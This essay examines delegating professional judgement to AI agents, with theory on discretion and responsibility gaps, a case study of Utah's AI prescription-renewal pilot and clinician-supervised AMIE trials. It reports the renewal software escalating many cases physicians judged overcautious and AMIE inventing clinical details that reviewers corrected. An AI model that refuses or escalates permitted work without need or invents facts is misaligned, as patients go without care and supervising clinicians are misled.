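# Delegating Professional Judgement to AI Agents: Ethical and Legal Limits

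## Delegation, discretion and the limits of a task

Delegation means giving someone else the authority to carry out a task or make a decision on one's behalf. A shop delegates when it lets a clerk approve refunds of up to £50, and a surgeon delegates when leaving the stitching to a junior colleague. Organisations now also delegate to AI agents, which are systems that take several steps towards a goal and use tools to act, for instance by sending messages, filing forms or spending money. Some of the work these agents do, such as renewing prescriptions or drafting arbitration awards, used to need a trained person. The ethical and legal debate is about which decisions an organisation may delegate to them, within what limits, and who is accountable for the result.

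Most of the vocabulary applies to the refund clerk. The shop is her principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf she acts. Its policy is to take back goods "in reasonable condition" within thirty days. That wording gives her discretion, which is room to choose where the rules allow more than one answer, such as whether scuffed boots are in reasonable condition. She has to pass a request for an £80 refund to the manager, which is called escalation, and she should also escalate a £40 request that she can't make sense of. The actions she may take without asking make up her delegation envelope, which designers can also write down formally for an AI agent.

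Her manager can check each refund before it is paid (prior review) or check a sample on Friday (retrospective review). Prior review can be less safe than it sounds, because a manager who has seen two hundred correct refunds in a row may sign the next one without reading it. When a machine produces the work under review, researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept output the reviewer should have checked and rejected.

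The clerk exercises bounded judgement, which is discretion over a defined kind of case, with aims, options, tools and stopping points set by someone else. The owner has strategic autonomy, which is the power to set or revise the aims, the limits or the allocation of resources, as well as to choose within them. For example, the owner can abolish refunds or close the shop and sell online. Neither of them makes safety-critical decisions, whose failure can directly cause death, serious injury or comparable harm. The pharmacist next door makes such decisions all day, often within narrower bounds than the clerk's, so a task that allows little discretion can still have serious consequences.

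Suppose the shop replaces the clerk with an AI agent, and the agent refuses a customer who was plainly entitled to her money. If no person controlled or could foresee what the agent did, perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Weak and strong discretion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of "discretion", which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate with examples. In the first, a person must use a standard that cannot be applied mechanically, as when a referee decides which boxer has won or a sergeant is ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers. In the second, a person has the last word, like the umpire at second base who rules that the runner beat the ball. Dworkin counted both as weak discretion. In the third, which he called strong discretion, a person is not bound by any standard set by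 the authority that granted the discretion. An example is a sergeant who is told to pick five men and given no further instructions.

The practical difference is in what counts as a mistake. The sergeant who puts a raw recruit among his "most experienced" soldiers has made a mistake, and so has the umpire who misjudges the runner, even if the ruling stands. The sergeant with a free choice of five men may choose foolishly or spitefully, and others may criticise him for it, but he has still carried out the order.

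Most professional judgement is weak discretion in the first sense. A doctor who decides whether a repeat prescription still suits a patient is applying a standard, and so is the clerk with the scuffed boots. This supports delegating to software, because where a standard exists, someone can compare the software's outputs with the answers that competent people give. (Whether a machine can judge at all, or only produce what a judge would have produced, is a separate dispute.) This comparison fails in hard cases, where competent people disagree. Where discretion is strong, there are no correct answers to test against. Strong discretion can still be trivial. A clerk with ten vouchers to give to whomever she likes has strong discretion but little or no strategic autonomy.

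### What a subordinate leaves unweighed

Discretion is what the principal leaves to the subordinate to decide. Chester Barnard, an American executive who wrote on management, was interested in when subordinates instead defer to the principal. He used the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that people follow without weighing them. The management paper *Chester Barnard's moral persuasion, authenticity, and trust* presents this idea alongside his "acceptance view of authority", which holds that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it.

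Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, adopted the idea as the "zone of acceptance". *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) defines accepting authority as letting another person's decision guide one's behaviour, whatever one thinks of its merits. Simon saw good reason for this, because it lets an organisation place each decision where the expertise is. A fireman's officers, for example, decide whether he uses a two-inch hose or an extinguisher. Simon added that authority in practice is "zoned" by subject. An officer may take operational orders from one superior and still follow the accounting department's rules on requisitions, so a subordinate can have several principals at once, each for a different part of the job.

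In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) built a model that contrasts sales and employment contracts. A sales contract fixes in advance what the seller will deliver, while an employment contract lets the employer choose the work later, within limits, in return for a wage. Simon used the model to work out when rational parties would prefer an employment contract and what limits they would place on the employer's authority. On his account, that authority is limited because the worker has her own interests to protect.

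No such bargain underlies an AI agent's zone of indifference. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, trace the zone in current systems to the safety filters that developers add after the main training and the instructions that operators write. The model complies with any request that triggers no hard violation. The clerk's zone is in some ways safer, because she would move the refund desk upstairs if told to but, one hopes, refuse to turn away customers with foreign accents, even though nobody wrote that exception into her job. The DeepMind researchers worry most about chains in which one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, because a slight misreading of the principal's intent can pass down the whole chain without any agent stopping it. They want designers to build in "dynamic cognitive friction", so that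 an agent challenges a request, or asks for a person to verify it, when the request is technically permissible but ambiguous in its context. It is hard to decide how much friction to build in, since an agent that queries every instruction is not much use.

### Five questions about a delegated job

Five questions help to place a given job between bounded judgement and strategic autonomy.

1. Who sets the aim? The clerk carries out a refund policy that the owner wrote. An agent with the instruction "improve customer loyalty" has to work out for itself what that means, and has taken over part of the aim.
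2. Who sets the options? The clerk can refund, refuse or escalate. Tomašev and colleagues describe a range from specific, prescriptive requests to full autonomy in pursuing sub-tasks, and towards the far end the agent makes up the menu as well as choosing from it.
3. Can anyone undo the act? A manager can delete a draft email but can't recall one that has gone out. Tomašev and colleagues also put executing a financial trade and deleting a database among the irreversible acts, and they want tighter control over those.
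4. Can anyone check the result? A mathematical proof is comparatively easy to verify. Open-ended research is not, and whoever delegates it needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight.
5. Who may widen the limits? If the clerk can raise her own ceiling from £50 to £500, the ceiling is only a suggestion.

The questions about aims, options and limits concern authority, and they largely determine how a task is classified. Whether an act can be undone and whether its results can be checked affect authority as well as risk. When nobody can reverse an act, the agent has had the final say, which is Dworkin's second sense of discretion, whether or not the principal meant to grant it. When nobody can check the results, the principal can't tell whether the agent stayed within its limits. An agent with a narrow written remit can therefore end up with much more freedom than its principal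 intended.

All five answers are matters of degree, and some may indicate more autonomy than others. A purchasing agent might have a fixed aim but be free to choose suppliers and sign contracts that the firm can't easily leave. "Bounded judgement" and "strategic autonomy" describe the two ends of the range. They are not legal categories, and a profession or a legislature may draw its own line elsewhere.

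### Handing over a task, a decision and the responsibility

If a manager approves a refund and a clerk counts out the money, the manager has delegated a task, but if the clerk decides whether the customer gets the refund, the manager has delegated a decision. Neither kind of delegation determines whether the manager has also transferred responsibility, so that the clerk now answers for the refund in the manager's place.

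Writers on AI delegation sometimes conflate authority, responsibility and accountability. Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions that includes the transfer of all three. Such a transfer often works between two people, because a clerk can explain herself, apologise or lose her job. With software, it is far from clear that there is anyone to take on the responsibility or accountability. A principal can authorise an AI agent to issue refunds by changing a setting, but can't make it an appropriate target of blame that way.

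"Responsibility" also has several meanings. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports a classification of them from a European Commission expert group on driverless vehicles. After a harm, there may be nobody to give a public account of it, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Before any harm, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who cultivates the habit of taking responsibility for what the machine does. A company can close one of these gaps and leave the rest open, for instance by paying every claim promptly without explaining what happened.

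### The responsibility gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the original form of the argument. It starts from a condition on blame: a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts, been able to decide freely and had alternatives.

The next premise is that it is clear who controls an ordinary machine. The manufacturer's manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator can use it predictably. Even a candle has an implicit manual. The person who lit it is responsible for the damage if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

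Matthias then argues that machines which learn break this arrangement. Their behaviour depends on what they encounter in use, so their makers can no longer predict it or work it out from the program. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The passenger did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer chose a sound algorithm, but the algorithm had since changed its own parameters.

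Matthias's fourth premise is that supervision won't restore the lost control, because it is often impossible or too expensive. He discusses a program that detects lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose. His last premise is that society won't give up such machines, since simpler ones can't do the work. He concludes that there is a growing class of harms for which nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

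He accepts that blameless harm already happens. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries about how common such cases will become.

The premise about prediction is the easiest to challenge. A manufacturer can't foresee which passenger the lift will strand, but it can estimate how often lifts strand passengers. Matthias dismisses such figures because a statistic is no guarantee against error. This seems too hasty, since people regularly answer for risks they knowingly ran without foreseeing the particular victim. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings but sets this question aside, though it may well matter most for a hospital or law firm that uses an AI agent. Many current agents also run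 on language models whose parameters stay fixed after training, so their unpredictability comes less from learning during use than from the difficulty of inspecting what they learned beforehand.

Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look harder to close than it is. In many legal systems, an employer pays for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Legislatures can write similar rules for software. Such rules settle who pays but leave open whom anyone may fairly resent. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the dispute over gaps maps onto an older one about the place of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, in a theory of responsibility.

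### Does responsibility stay with whoever delegates?

The most direct reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. Danaher discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's view that a person who delegates a task keeps full responsibility for the result. If a hospital management team lets a machine divide a budget between treatments, Di Nucci sees no reason why the managers should be less responsible than if they had divided it themselves. Sven Nyholm similarly argues that because people can be responsible for what others do under their direction, they can also be responsible for machines they direct. Others want designers to secure this link in advance through what they call "meaningful human control". Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that either the outcome can be traced to a human being, who is then responsible, or there is no fitting subject of blame and the demand for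 one was confused.

The reply is convincing in the refund case because the shop picked the software, could have tested it on old claims and can switch it off. But we should be careful about who "chose to delegate". Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zones" for arrangements in which the human user of an automated system is blamed, despite typically having had no say in its design. An assistant whose employer makes her click "approve" on four hundred machine decisions a day has very little choice, and her name on the record shouldn't relieve the people who set up the job of responsibility.

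Danaher accepts that people can answer for the decision to delegate, but denies that this makes them fully responsible for what the machine then chooses. His argument concerns tragic choices, where two moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People can pretend the conflict doesn't exist, make the decision and live with it, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it to another person moves the distress to them, as happens with content moderators, who look at violent material so that others don't have to. A machine, so far as anyone can tell, suffers nothing. Danaher therefore welcomes some responsibility gaps, because delegating to a machine could spare people a burden they never deserved, provided that nobody traces the blame back to them afterwards.

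Danaher's conditions are that the system must be reliable and address the moral trade-off, and that people must keep enough hard choices for themselves that their own moral agency doesn't weaken. He also considers the objection that companies will use his argument to launder their agency. Critics have accused Facebook of something like this, because it cited the complexity of its algorithms when antisemitic advertising categories came to light. Danaher answers that the public should openly deliberate about whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it. For serious unforeseen harms, he suggests social insurance funds that would compensate victims without holding an individual liable.

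These conditions narrow the argument considerably. Wrongly refusing a refund or renewing the wrong drug is not a tragic choice, because there was a right answer and the agent missed it. The argument is stronger when an agent divides scarce treatment or money among people who all have a claim to it. Even then, somebody has to certify that the choice is tragic and the system is reliable, and they can be wrong about either.

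## Prescription renewals by an AI in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system built by Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term medicines. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The plan is for the system to renew prescriptions without a doctor, and Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, describes Utah as the first US state to let a chatbot do so.

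A wrong renewal can put someone in hospital, and most of the dispute is about what happens when the doctors stop checking first.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and can't see a doctor for six weeks. She can ask Doctronic to renew her prescription instead. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Although it is titled a draft, all the parties signed it in October 2025.

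1. Doctronic has to tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. She then proves who she is, with selfies and a photo ID according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and the dose and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it turns her away with an email address for technical support.
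3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a clinician with a Utah licence.
4. It interviews her about why she takes lisinopril, whether the drug is working, any side effects, her other medicines and supplements, her allergies, and any recent illnesses or laboratory tests.
5. It screens her answers for interactions and other reasons not to take the drug. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* names First Data Bank, a drug database, as the source for this check.
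6. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the prescription came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. When the pilot began, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients the software didn't clear, according to Medical Economics (2026).

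The interview calls for most of the medical judgement, and it relies heavily on what the patient says. A pharmacist objected in Drug Topics (2026) that the system, unlike a pharmacist, can't take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril. If our patient feels fine and hasn't measured her blood pressure since spring, the software has little information to use.

### The limits and the three phases

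Doctronic may renew only the 192 drugs on a list attached to the agreement, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software can't start a new prescription, change a patient's treatment or renew controlled drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. Co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company also left out all injectable drugs. The signed list does, though, include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

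This is a clear case of bounded judgement. The patient's own doctor set the aim when prescribing the drug, the software can only renew or escalate, and Doctronic can't widen the limits without written approval from the state's AI office. The remaining discretion is weak in Dworkin's sense.

Human review loosens in three phases.

1. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every AI-generated renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
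2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses the escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

Press accounts often describe these phases differently from the agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic samples 10% of cases as early as the second phase. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, says physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. With nine classes on the list, that would mean 2,250 prior reviews, whereas the agreement counts 250 patients in total.

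Under the agreement, Doctronic must measure how often physicians agree with the software, but it does not need a particular score to move to the next phase. The state has said only that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" first.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed that 9%, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

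The table scales these percentages up to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agrees | 655 |
| – first physician wants more information, second would renew | 43 |
| – neither physician would renew on the information given | 22 |
| Software escalates | 280 |
| – physician agrees that it should have | 193 |
| – physician finds the escalation overcautious | 87 |

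The 22 cases matter most for safety because, in the third phase, the software would send renewals like these straight to the pharmacy, and physicians would look at one or two of them afterwards.

Agreement with physicians is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the renewals were safe. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might not know about it either. Automation bias could also lead a physician to approve a renewal too easily. A second physician reviewed only the disagreements, so nobody rechecked the 655 cases in which the first physician and the software agreed, even though both could have been wrong.

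The 97% figure is also generous because it requires only one approval out of two. In the State of Utah's presentation *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the Medical Licensing Board that clinicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair reason not to expect 100%. But two doctors can agree about a patient and both be wrong, and the published figures don't include patient outcomes.

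When the pilot began, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, a figure that is still cited. It appears to come from a company study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. In that study, the AI's treatment plans aligned with the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched theirs in only 81%. The pilot's 91% is more relevant because renewing long-term medicines differs from urgent care.

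### What a clean record can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. If this remained true for all 250 patients in the first phase, how reassuring would it be?

Let $p$ be the true chance of a serious event in one case, and treat the cases as independent. The chance of seeing no event in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, we can rule out any $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. For small $p$, the expression is close to $e^{-pn}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, so the highest rate we can't rule out is roughly

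$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 cases, it gives an upper limit of 1.2%, so a first phase without a serious event is still compatible with a rate of up to 12 per 1,000 patients. Another 1,000 patients without a serious event would lower the limit to 0.24%. Doctronic would need about 30,000 cases without a serious event to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

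Even these limits make the software look safer than the evidence warrants. In the first phase, a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the pills, so the absence of harm is evidence about the software and the physician together. The second phase is the first test of the software alone. The patients are also spread over 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so a fault that affects only flecainide could easily be missed.

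According to the web page, outsiders who tried to misuse the system in a test found potential vulnerabilities. The AI office judged that the safeguards substantially limit harm to typical users. It acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of the system's benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### The rules that Utah set aside

Utah accommodated Doctronic by agreeing not to enforce some of the state's existing rules. In 2024, the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax particular rules for one company for a limited time. This kind of scheme is called a regulatory sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also sign each agreement. For Doctronic, this was the Division of Professional Licensing.

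The Division agreed not to treat the software's renewals as unlawful conduct, a category that includes practising without a licence. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, and agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. These terms apply only to renewals that follow the agreed procedure. Either Doctronic or the AI office can end the arrangement at any time.

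A state can't waive federal law, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, thinks Doctronic's system counts as a device. In KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, he complains that neither the federal nor the state checks are in use.

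Utah argues that the sandbox is itself a check, since Doctronic must report every month and the state can cancel the arrangement. This is reasonable, but the state relied at first on data that Doctronic collected and its own physicians produced, and Aaron doubts that the data are sound. The FDA has also only signaled restraint and could change its mind.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

If the software renews our patient's lisinopril when it shouldn't and she is harmed, she can sue Doctronic. The agreement preserves her legal remedies. The Division has promised not to discipline the named prescriber, but that promise doesn't protect the prescriber from a lawsuit. Doctronic must also cover any losses the AI office and the Division suffer from claims about its work.

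It is less clear whether she would win. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says it is uncertain whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts.

Doctronic's terms of service made matters worse for patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It also denied that its services create a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the denial and the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic was, in practice, exercising the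 kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims, although the company's original proposal had called renewals "repetitive administrative tasks". The state's presentation to the Board lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but doesn't require insurance. The company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. That may well be enough to pay a claim, but the agreement sets no minimum cover and doesn't require Doctronic to keep the policy.

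### The Medical Licensing Board against the state

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires someone to reassess the dose, side effects, possible interactions and whether the drug still works, so a renewal is not a routine task. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

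Mello raised a related concern in *JAMA Health Forum*, a medical journal. As *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises it, doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. A patient who renews from home might miss that visit.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials said the pilot was already operating safely because several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and physicians were checking every renewal. They also noted that the Board's role is advisory and complained that its letter should have come out of a public meeting.

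This reply covers only the first phase, but the Board objected to automated renewals as such, which begin in the second. If the pilot is safe because a physician checks everything, that safety does not justify ending the checks. The failure to consult the Board is also hard to defend. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, promised to share its results with the state medical board, so someone involved had considered the Board well before launch.

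The state made its better argument in its May memorandum, which compares the software with what patients get now. Busy clinics often process refills in queues, and a covering clinician approves each one after a limited review. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. If a patient would otherwise go without medicine, an imperfect renewal may be safer.

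The AI office admitted that the comparison has gaps. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Surescripts mainly shows which drugs a patient has collected. It doesn't reliably show whether her kidneys are failing or whether a hospital has told her to stop taking a drug. Such changes matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

The office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record or a video appointment, but decided this would exclude too many people. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and record the reason when a patient declines.

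The critics won some changes. The office proposed removing flecainide and similar heart drugs from the list. The software would have to ask about bleeding before renewing a blood thinner, and the patient would need to see a physician at about day 90. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test on file. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list already excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The state said in its presentation that it had removed one drug, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts the number at two.

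The American College of Physicians wants the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective. Mello had already criticised the pilot in March for having no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and Fierce Healthcare reports that it also has a joint working group with the Board. The evaluation's findings don't seem to be public yet.

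The initial twelve months of the agreement ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, and it isn't clear from public accounts whether the state granted it.

### Scope creep

Mello warned early on about "scope creep", in which a single approval leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first envisaged. She also used the term for changes that a company can make to a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

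The first has largely happened. In mid-March 2026, about ten weeks after Doctronic's launch and before the state had published any results, Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health for a chatbot that renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the chatbot can't diagnose patients, start treatment or change a dose, and that it must escalate higher-risk cases. This was a modest step, because Doctronic's list already included common antidepressants such as sertraline.

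Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three of the pilots that Utah announced on 5 October, two of which go beyond renewals. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor disorders and draft exercise plans for them. Nolla Health's app will score a patient's acne from facial photographs and write a first prescription.

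Doctronic renews prescriptions for drugs that a clinician has already decided the patient needs, while Nolla's app writes prescriptions without a clinician having made that decision. Utah moved from the first arrangement to the second in nine months, while Doctronic was still in its first phase.

On paper, scrutiny has not weakened as use has widened. Nolla's app can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Before it moves to a new phase, physicians must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, and it must not have missed any case that needed immediate escalation. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% threshold if only the first physician's opinion counted. Nolla also met the Board before launch, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party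 evaluators will oversee the expanded programme.

Nolla's physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards. Even if none of these 500 patients had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. That rate would be alarming for a blood thinner, but it is less worrying for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling.

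Mello's other worry, about changes to an approved system, is unresolved. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because its physicians found many escalations overcautious. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs later. The state can block new drugs because the drug list is part of the agreement, and state officials have said they aren't rushing to reduce overcaution. However, the agreement doesn't require a retuned system to repeat the first phase. Physicians might approve a cautious version for 250 patients, and the company could then loosen it and continue in the second phase on the basis of the old results.

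### Should software hold a licence?

The sandbox is temporary, so Utah will eventually need a permanent rule. One option in the state's presentation to the Board is an AI licence similar to a physician's. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would keep the power to enforce its rules. Doctronic's three phases resemble a residency, in which a junior doctor works with less supervision over time. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania also favours a licensing framework, because patients need common standards for when an AI is ready to practise.

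A licence would be better than separate agreements with each company, since everyone would know the test in advance. But the analogy with doctors is weaker after the exam. A doctor who passes has shown broad competence, while a system that renews lisinopril well may be useless at anything else. An update can also change every copy of the system at once. And since software can't be deterred by the threat of losing a licence, the threat would have to deter the company. A sensible licence would probably cover one task and one version of the system, and name a company responsible for both.

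The presentation also lists "collaborative practice", in which a doctor oversees the AI. This is closest to how Doctronic has operated so far. It would keep a doctor responsible but save much less of the doctor's time.

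## Experiments in which clinicians supervise an AI

There was no answer key for the software's renewals that Utah's physicians checked. Researchers who write their own cases know the correct answers, so they can count how often an AI is wrong and how often the supervising doctor notices. In these experiments the AI systems have mostly done well, but the evidence that supervision improves their work is much weaker.

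### An AI that takes the history but gives no advice

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that interviews patients and works out what might be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE. It may ask a patient anything relevant but may not give her individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation about her treatment, tests or habits. A physician reviews the case later and decides what to tell her.

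Three programs share the work. The first asks the patient broad questions, then questions that test the most likely diagnoses. The second screens each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times. The third turns the conversation into a note with four standard parts (what the patient reports, what can be observed or measured, the assessment and the plan) and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the transcript, note and message on one screen and can edit the note and message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

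The AI has discretion over what to ask and when to stop, but a physician must review its conclusions before they reach the patient. The physician who approves the message remains accountable for it.

To test the arrangement, the researchers had actors play patients in 60 scenarios over text chat. Each scenario ran three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. (In the United States, both of these professions diagnose and treat patients, often with some physician oversight.) The clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice as the AI and write the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had produced them, and were told to act as if they were accountable for the outcome. A third set of physicians rated the results.

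| Share of scenarios | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice given | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The AI also covered more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, 64% compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Another AI produced the diagnosis figures by grading the answers against the key, though the physicians' ratings showed a difference in the same direction.

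Adherence to the limits is harder to score than it appears from the table. Only one rater judged each conversation, and when three people labelled earlier AMIE dialogues for medical advice, they agreed 80% of the time. In one borderline case, the AI told a patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure would be helpful but that her latest reading was fine for now. Raters judged that the AI had definitely given advice in none of its conversations, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 5% of theirs, and physicians in 15%.

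These results don't show that the AI is a better clinician, because Google designed the workflow around the AI, and the human participants had never worked this way or been trained to. Physicians in particular learn to work towards a diagnosis while they take the history, and they are used to telling patients what they think. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using their comparison to judge real practice.

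Reviewing one of the AI's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation time came from an earlier study, and doctors don't normally see patients by text, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be quite different. The AI's cases took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' cases, probably because the AI's notes were wordier.

Raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in the other 43. Edits to the clinicians' drafts helped more often. This may partly reflect regression to the mean, since a strong draft has more room to get worse. The reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what makes a good note. Still, the raters thought that reviewers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43% of the AI's cases.

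Reviewers consistently corrected details the AI had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up plans. Invented symptoms are easy to catch because the transcript is on the same screen, but reviewers have only their own opinion to check a doubtful diagnosis against.

### A hundred patients in Boston

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with it up to five days before an appointment. This version had looser limits, since it told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, but it was supervised more closely. A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, if the AI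 might cause harm, or if the patient wanted to stop.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Supervisors made remarks to patients in three cases, once because the AI had described a past operation as upcoming. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could be as high as 3% even after a hundred conversations without one. The clinic had screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and the patients knew someone was watching.

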